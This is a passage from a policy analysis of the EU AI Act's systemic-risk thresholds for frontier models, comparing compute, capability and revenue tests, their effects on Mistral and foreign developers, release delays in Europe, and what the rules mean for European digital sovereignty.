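Erben and colleagues also describe a moving threshold, for example one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If Grok-3 is the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have listed models above it, and Meta would too if it released a model of Behemoth's size. Mistral and the Chinese firms would not be covered.

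The number of models covered would grow much more slowly than under a fixed threshold. In Epoch's median scenario, 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, which is within the range of 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. The count is 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one.

A moving threshold would make compliance harder to plan. Most leading developers keep their compute secret, so a smaller company couldn't work out the threshold unless the Commission published it. One company's very large training run could also suddenly release its competitors from their duties, although their models would be as dangerous as before. If xAI trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and Grok-3 would fall below it. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the trend across several frontier models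 instead of a single run, which would reduce this problem.

### The objection that efficient training defeats any compute threshold

*Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the American firm Cravath, argues that compute is only one input to a model and that developers keep finding ways to use less of it. It cites mixture-of-experts models, distillation and Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. It also warns that a developer might stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation, and so release a model that makes more errors than it would have with more training.

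The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects in principle to a one-dimensional compute threshold. It considers the threshold a significant departure from the original AI Act, which regulated uses without favouring any technology.

Erben and colleagues accept much of the efficiency argument. They say the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because some models now perform better by computing for longer while they answer, and this computation doesn't count as training when it is done for users after release. They still consider compute the best measure available before release.

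How much the objection matters depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, they would have to keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and would soon be regulating small companies and universities. If they want to cover only the most advanced models of the day, efficiency matters less, because developers with the most chips can use the same techniques and usually stay ahead. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which favours a threshold that rises over time.

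DeepSeek's V3 is a difficult case for either threshold because it is a strong model that falls well below both. Its training compute was a third of the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP and would have been 3% of a 10^26 threshold.

### Testing capabilities or the size of the company

A capability test would directly assess DeepSeek's models. It is also the option most likely to bring in Chinese firms, because several of their open models outscore Mistral's Large 4 on general tests but fall below 10^25 FLOP on published compute figures. Mistral would probably stay out under a test of general ability, but a test of cybersecurity skills might bring it in.

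A capability test would be difficult to run fairly. Developers can't run it before training, and results depend on which tasks a model refuses. A regulator relying on the cyber test that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused would have put Mistral under the safety duties before Anthropic or OpenAI. Even *Key concerns*, which prefers capability evaluations in principle, concedes that benchmarks become outdated too quickly to give legal certainty. It asks for a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold, but only companies with weaker models would have a reason to choose it, so it would mostly give them an easier exemption.

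California and New York combine compute thresholds with financial ones. California's law, in force since January 2026, defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covers models distilled from them, where the Commission's counting rules leave a gap.

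New York's cost condition will matter more as chips become cheaper. A GB300, a recent NVIDIA chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours. At less than $3.60 per chip-hour, training a model with that much compute would cost less than $100 million, and the model would fall outside the law.

If the EU kept the 10^25 threshold and added California's revenue condition, the large American companies would still be covered, as would ByteDance and Huawei if they sell their models in Europe. Mistral would be exempt until its revenue passed $500 million. The weakness is that a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, especially if anyone can download it. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risk.

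| Rule | American firms covered | Chinese firms covered | European firms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, NVIDIA | ByteDance, Z.ai and Huawei, if their large models are on the EU market | Mistral |
| Raise to 10^26 | xAI, Anthropic, very probably OpenAI and Google | None on published figures | None |
| One-tenth of Grok-3's compute | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, possibly Meta | None on published figures | None |
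| Capability test | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, others depending on scores | Possibly DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot | Mistral, if the test gives weight to cybersecurity |
| 10^25 and $500 million in revenue | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, NVIDIA | ByteDance and Huawei, if on the EU market | Mistral, once its revenue is high enough |

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP would also bring in more firms over time. The best-known Chinese open-weight developers had used 30% to 70% of that much training compute, according to their last published figures.

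### How long 10^26 would spare Mistral

Take a cluster of 13,800 GB300 chips, the number that press reports have given for a Mistral data centre near Paris. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) gives no chip count for any site, so this is an illustration and not a confirmed inventory. With a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation:

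13,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.40 = 1.38 × 10^19 FLOP per second

| Training compute | Time at 40% utilisation | Time at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 8 days | 17 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |

The 3,800 chips that trained Large 4 would need about ten months to reach 10^26 at 40% utilization, which is too long for a practical training run. The larger cluster could reach it in one long run. Judging by hardware alone, then, a 10^26 threshold might exempt Mistral for only one generation of models.

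Mistral has the chips to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but it might not use them for that. A model with Large 4's 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, roughly nine times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. With 30 trillion tokens, the model would need about 560 billion active parameters, more than eleven times as many as Large 4. Mistral would have to build a very different model or use an unusual amount of compute for reinforcement learning.

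Mistral's record also suggests that it would stay below 10^26 FLOP for longer. Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Large 2 is about the same as the upper estimate for Large 4, which came out more than two years later. If Mistral's training compute instead grew at the frontier's pace of 4.6 times a year from here, it would reach 10^26 FLOP between late 2027 and spring 2028.

Mistral plans to build up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that would power about 500,000 GB300s. Much of this capacity is for customers, who can commit to it for several years at a time. But a tenth of the chips, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. If Mistral builds what it has planned, a lack of hardware will no longer keep it below the higher threshold.

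## Does the pattern of burden remove the conflict with European sovereignty?

Digital sovereignty is Europe's ability to decide for itself which digital technology it builds, uses and regulates. Critics of the AI Act say that strict rules for the most capable models weaken it, because they hold back the European companies that could replace foreign suppliers. Defenders reply that the companies under the strictest rules are mostly foreign. Set out in steps, their argument is:

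1. The Act's added safety duties apply only to providers of systemic-risk models.
2. Nearly all of these providers are American or Chinese.
3. A rule that binds mainly foreign firms does not hold back European ones.
4. So Europe's rules for frontier models do not conflict with its sovereignty.

People who want strict enforcement have made parts of this argument. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes frontier models as AI "that Europe isn't building" and points out that the systemic-risk rules already reach developers outside the EU. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, went further in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, arguing, according to Uuk, that full enforcement would benefit European companies. The four steps are a reconstruction that combines these claims.

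### What the critics object to

The added duties apply only to systemic-risk models, so Aleph Alpha, whose Kolibri model is at 4% of the compute threshold, has none of them. But the argument therefore applies only to objections to those duties, not to a company's complaints about data-protection law, the copyright rules or the requirements for high-risk systems. Critics have objected to different parts of the law at different times.

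In November 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act's final text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then usually called. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risks come from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying models.

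Mistral, founded that April, argued for the same division. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the Act to remain a law about product safety. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, also campaigned against the model rules. They objected to all duties specific to models, including those that became the systemic-risk obligations.

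The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The agreement of December 2023 made the model duties binding, but it reserved the heavier ones for systemic-risk models and gave open-source models a partial exemption. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had campaigned in the name of European independence and then partnered with a large American company. The deal suggests that Mistral's interests don't always align with Europe's independence from American companies, though it doesn't make Mistral's argument about regulation wrong.

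Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* notes that Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the European Commission on competitiveness cited the additional requirements for general-purpose models as an example of precautionary regulation that hinders innovation. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, was referring to the requirements for models above a compute threshold, so his complaint concerns the systemic-risk duties. He wrote almost a year before those duties began to apply, so he could not yet show that they had slowed any European developer.

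The business letter of 3 July 2025 asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulations, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, count 46 chief executives among the signatories. Mensch was one of them. The pause would have covered the systemic-risk duties, but most of the other signatories ran companies that use AI and had no prospect of training a model with 10^25 FLOP. Within a month, Mistral had signed the whole Code of Practice, including the chapter on systemic risk.

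The Commission refused the general pause. The 2026 amendments postponed only the high-risk rules, so companies won a delay for the rules that affected more of them, while the rules for models stayed on schedule. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* criticises that delay. The Commission justified it by saying that technical standards were late, but CeSIA points out that Article 41 would have let the Commission write temporary specifications in the meantime. Jordamøn (2026), in *LLMs on Lockdown*, observed that the EU had pushed back other deadlines while keeping its scrutiny of the most powerful systems.

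Industry groups also objected to the Code of Practice. In Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve European associations called the reporting obligations in the third draft too cumbersome. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American companies, called the final version overly prescriptive and said it placed a higher burden on companies that sign, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. These complaints partly concern systemic risk, because the Code has a chapter on it, but the Code is voluntary.

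Mistral's own requests in 2026 were mostly about other laws. In its playbook for European AI, Mistral asks the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act, data-protection law, the Data Act, competition rules for large platforms and two cybersecurity laws. It also wants shared templates and a single portal for reporting incidents. The playbook mentions systemic risk in only one clause, where Mistral asks the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models. The Act already contains a numerical threshold, so Mistral is probably asking for a clearer or updated test, but it doesn't say whether it wants the threshold raised.

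Another of Mistral's proposals could affect the systemic-risk duties more. Mistral wants new rules to apply only once the relevant standards and guidelines are available. If applied strictly, this principle would have postponed the Article 55 duties, which still have no harmonised European standard. Mistral also wants developers of general-purpose models to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

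In *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, October 2026), 59 European entrepreneurs, scientists and business leaders ask the EU to simplify its "entire digital rulebook". Their specific proposals under that heading are a single set of company rules for all member states and common treatment of employee stock options, with no mention of the systemic-risk duties. Most of the letter concerns capital, computing power and research institutions.

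In their November 2026 letter, which is directly about the systemic-risk duties, the three civil society groups want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Enforcement could plausibly help European companies in two ways. It would make American developers bear costs that Mistral accepted when it signed the Code. It could also protect European companies that use AI or simply run computers, since the groups say AI systems attacked European IT systems this year. But if Large 4 is above the threshold, full enforcement would apply to Mistral as well.

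French policy is less clear. In November 2026 President Macron launched the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a joint statement that describes safe and secure AI as a "common responsibility". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA said it was too weak. A voluntary pledge by companies is close to the self-regulation that France wanted in 2023, so the statement is not clearly a reversal of France's position.

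So the defenders' argument addresses a complaint that the three governments made in 2023 and Draghi repeated in 2024, but it is much less relevant to what European companies have asked for since.

### One covered firm can matter more than eleven

The claim that nearly all covered providers are American or Chinese is roughly right. Eleven of the twelve developers known to have passed the threshold by mid-2025 were from outside Europe, though the Chinese ones may not have placed their large models on the EU market.

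However, counting firms may be the wrong way to measure the effect on sovereignty. Mistral is one of twelve developers worldwide, but the only one in the EU. Europeans could still buy from Google or Anthropic if the rules slowed OpenAI, but no other EU company has a model of that size if they slowed Mistral.

European plans also depend heavily on Mistral. When the company announced its programme for new European data centres in August 2026, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution, said that Mistral embodied Europe's ambition for sovereign infrastructure. Mistral published this endorsement in its own announcement, along with similar ones from the chip-equipment maker ASML and other companies, so it is partly marketing. But these organisations do have reasons to want Mistral to succeed. Mistral's playbook would increase the reliance on the company by having EU institutions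 use European AI for their own work whenever a viable European option exists.

A defender of the rules can reply that they may cover a firm without holding it back. Mistral voluntarily signed the chapter on systemic risk and had outside partners test Large 4 before releasing the weights. Governments, banks and armed forces, which are natural customers for a European supplier, would probably ask for tested models and secure infrastructure even without the Act.

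If the duties turned out to be too heavy for Mistral, the EU could help the company without removing the duties for everyone. It could give Mistral early advice, finish the technical standards or open the regulatory sandboxes to model developers. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would release Mistral, but also Meta and NVIDIA.

The reply is convincing for Mistral's present situation. But it depends on how much the duties burden Mistral in practice, an empirical question that can't be answered from the list of covered firms. The duties could seriously harm Mistral even if nearly all the other covered firms are foreign.

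### Costs for smaller firms

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a rule binding mainly foreign firms does not hold back European ones. The claim depends on the assumptions that the rule affects only the firms it covers and that a rule that is the same for all firms burdens them equally.

A European developer above the threshold has the same duties as an American one but usually less revenue, so the fixed costs of compliance take up a larger share of that revenue. Mistral says in its playbook that fragmented and duplicate reporting places "a disproportionate burden on smaller actors". That passage is about reporting the same things under several laws, but the same reasoning applies to the fixed costs of the systemic-risk duties.

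Mistral's disadvantage depends on which company it is competing with. OpenAI and Google have the same duties as Mistral for the covered models they sell in Europe, though Mistral has less revenue. Mistral can't realistically leave the EU, its home market, but ByteDance could avoid the duties by keeping its largest models out of the EU, and then compete with Mistral in Asia or Africa without those costs.

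Still, the amounts are probably small next to the cost of building frontier AI. A company that plans up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030 is unlikely to change its plans because of the salaries of a small compliance team. The cost would matter more to a new company whose first large model slightly exceeds the threshold. No such European company exists today, though it is the kind that a sovereignty policy would be meant to create.

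### Whether the threshold deters European developers

A developer might avoid these costs by staying below 10^25 FLOP. If many European developers did this, the list of covered firms would be mostly foreign because of the rule, and it would be circular to cite the absence of European firms as evidence that the rule doesn't harm them.

If the threshold deterred European developers, we would expect several of their models to fall slightly below it. There is little sign of this. Kolibri and EuroLLM-9B are far too small for the threshold to have influenced their size. Apertus comes closer, but its developers used a common amount of training data for a model of its size.

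Mistral's Large 3 fits the pattern better, since its training compute was probably between about 40% and 90% of the threshold. But its mixture-of-experts design, which keeps compute down, was by then standard among Chinese developers who had much less reason to think about European law. Mistral also released Large 4, which is more likely above the threshold than below it, two months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

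Europeans who explain why their region builds so few large models mostly cite a lack of money. The 59 signatories of the October 2026 letter say that Europe has far less money and computing power than its rivals and is worse at helping companies grow. Mistral AI's playbook puts Europe's share of global venture capital at 5%, against 52% for the United States. It also says that European insurers and pension funds put less than 1% of their assets into AI and deep technology, compared with 5% to 10% for their American counterparts.

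The systemic-risk duties could deter European developers without the effect showing up in the data on models. A founder who decides against starting a frontier company in Europe leaves no training run to count, and an investor who turns down a European developer rarely publishes the reason. The open letters are limited evidence too, because the companies that signed them had an interest in asking for money as well as lighter rules. But a shortage of capital explains the pattern well enough without a deterrent effect, and there appears to be no public example of a European developer that stopped below the threshold to avoid the duties.

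### Foreign models that arrive late or not at all

Most European AI companies build products on models from elsewhere instead of training frontier models. A rule that binds only foreign developers could therefore hurt these companies if the developers release their models late in Europe or withhold them.

The best evidence on this comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared EU and UK release dates with those in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

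| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number, from the rounded shares | 41 | 26 |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays for the model ranked best at the time | One (Claude 3 Opus) | None |

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on its web app in the EU 71 days after the American release. But it opened the API in both places at the same time, so European software companies could build on the model immediately, and the delay affected people who wanted to use the app.

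The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases across the EU and the UK mainly to regulation. The main cause was data-protection law, especially uncertainty over whether companies could train models on personal data. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Figueiredo (2026) makes this distinction in the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

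The comparison with the UK supports this. British data-protection law is very similar to the EU's, but the AI Act does not apply in the UK. If the cases with a shared cause are about equally common in both places, EU-only rules could explain at most the difference, roughly 15 releases. Even that is probably too many, because the researchers attribute the difference to stricter enforcement and slower guidance from EU data-protection authorities.

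Individual cases are similar. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in Europe in 2023 after the Irish data-protection regulator raised concerns, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In 2024 OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in the UK before the EU, and Euronews mentioned the GDPR as a possible reason. Apple kept iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a computer, out of the EU because of a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Euronews put the feature first in a 2025 list of late products, but it isn't a language model, and the systemic-risk duties didn't cause its delay.

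Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold its multimodal models from the EU is the clearest example of harm to European companies. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out that because Meta offered the models under an open licence, European companies would not be able to use them either. They could still use the text-only model. Meta still planned to release the multimodal models in the UK, and suggested that its problem was less with the text of the GDPR than with how long EU regulators took to interpret it.

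Companies have sometimes blamed the AI Act as well. In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company would "cease operating" if it couldn't comply, DW reported a year later. OpenAI stayed in Europe and later signed the whole Code of Practice. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point. That suspicion is hard to test, but it is a good reason to rely more on release dates than on companies' statements about the law.

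The GovAI study does not measure the effect of enforcing the systemic-risk duties. The Act's model rules applied during only the last ten months of its data, when the Commission could not yet enforce them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A developer that is unsure whether its safety report is good enough might now launch in the United States first. Markeviciute (2026) also cautions in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the AI Act's effects are still to come. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told her that policymakers should consider delays when they design AI rules.

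The trend is favourable for now, as delays became less common over the eight years. The researchers found no publicly released model that the four companies delayed or withheld in the EU in the first five months of 2026. The systemic-risk duties already applied to new models then, so they had not by themselves driven foreign developers away.

### The cut-off of June 2026

European users did lose access to a leading model two weeks before the GovAI researchers published their study, but the cause was a US government order. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it had to disable both models for every customer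 to comply. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The US government cited national security. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it said the demonstration it reviewed involved only minor, already known software weaknesses. Customers got Fable 5 back after more than two weeks, according to the newsletter AInauten.

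A European company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have lost the model with almost no warning. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday. The Commission, by contrast, must follow a legal procedure before it restricts a model, and it did not yet have the power to do so. The GovAI researchers conclude that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

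Foreign governments and companies can also limit access from the start. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected organisations, and CEPS reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking to be included. Having to ask a private American company for access to a model that could threaten European networks affects the EU's sovereignty, and a count of regulated firms does not measure that effect.

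### Pressure from Washington

A rule that falls mostly on foreign firms can still harm European ones if a foreign government retaliates. The US government has objected. In early 2025, Vice-President JD Vance called the European approach to AI restrictive and paralysing, and the administration later accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code of Practice.

Caroli and Uuk write that the Code came out in July 2025 instead of May partly because of criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The two-month delay did Europe little harm, but the US government had influenced the timing of a European rule, which is a small loss of Europe's ability to regulate independently.

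The threats became more specific in December 2025, when the Office of the US Trade Representative said the United States could impose fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what the office called discriminatory treatment of American ones. It named Mistral, the European company with the most to lose from the AI Act's frontier rules, among those that benefit from the American market. The office was complaining about European lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives in general, not the systemic-risk duties in particular.

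There is no documented case of the US government punishing European companies because of the systemic-risk duties. The June 2026 order does not count, because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere and its stated reason was security. But enforcement is only a few months old, and the Commission has not yet fined an American developer under these rules. If that changed, Mistral would be vulnerable because it trained Large 4 on American chips, and an export restriction could do it far more damage than Article 55.

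Some developments make retaliation less likely. Jordamøn reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration moved towards mandatory evaluation of frontier models, which makes it harder for the administration to object to evaluation in principle. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that in September leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

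The Commission has continued anyway. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen acknowledged in October that Washington opposed international rules, and said the EU would keep enforcing its own. The Commission's willingness to resist this pressure is also part of Europe's sovereignty. If the EU stopped enforcing the Act against American firms for fear of retaliation, it would be protecting its own companies by giving up some of its ability to regulate.

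### What the argument proves under each meaning of sovereignty

People who argue about sovereignty often want different things, so the same four steps can be a good argument to one of them and nearly irrelevant to another.

If sovereignty means protecting European firms, the argument shows at most that foreign companies pay most of the direct cost of the systemic-risk duties. This is a useful answer to the claim that those duties are a general burden on European AI, since almost no European developer has them. But the argument doesn't show that the duties leave Mistral unharmed, or that they wouldn't harm a second European company trying to catch up.

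The duties are also a poor way to protect European firms, because they apply equally to any provider above the threshold. Mistral's playbook includes a more direct method, which is to give European companies preference in public purchasing of strategic technologies. To qualify, a company would have to be based in the EU, do a substantial part of its work there and be controlled by Europeans. These criteria would favour Mistral over OpenAI.

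If sovereignty means control over foreign companies in Europe, the case for the rules is much stronger. The rules let the Commission demand information from OpenAI, test its models and order it to reduce a risk. Under this definition, it's an advantage that most of the covered firms are foreign, since Europe would otherwise have little influence over them. The argument doesn't depend on European firms being unaffected, because a government can have good reasons to regulate its own companies too.

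However, Europe has less control over models that anyone can download. The think tank CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, but the weights remained available, including on Hugging Face. It proposes placing duties on the platforms that distribute models. This would make it harder for ordinary companies to obtain a banned model, though determined users could still find a copy elsewhere. The Act applies to any provider on the EU market, so CEPS overstates the problem when it writes that DeepSeek is not subject to European enforcement, though a fine could be hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe.

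The Commission can order an American company to take a model off the European market, but it can't order the company to keep one there, which is the power Europeans needed in June 2026.

The argument is weakest when sovereignty means reducing dependence on foreign technology. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), written after the American cut-off, calls for more computing power in Europe, more research talent and European models at the frontier. The systemic-risk duties provide none of these, so the EU could fully enforce them against OpenAI and Anthropic and remain just as dependent on both companies.

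Open-weight models partly resolve the conflict, because nobody can switch off a copy that a European company runs on its own machines. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes that Chinese models dominate this field. Even Mistral now offers customers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. Mistral describes sovereignty as control over which models a customer uses, where they run and who supplies the computing power. By that definition, a Chinese model in a French data centre can count as sovereign, but Europe would still depend on Z.ai for the next version, which Z.ai could keep closed.

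Under this meaning of sovereignty, it is bad news for Europe that nearly all covered firms are foreign, because it means Europe has few frontier developers. It would also stop being true if European policy succeeded. With four or five European companies above the threshold, defenders of the rules could no longer say that nearly all the burden falls on foreign firms, and would have to show that the duties justify the burden on European developers too.
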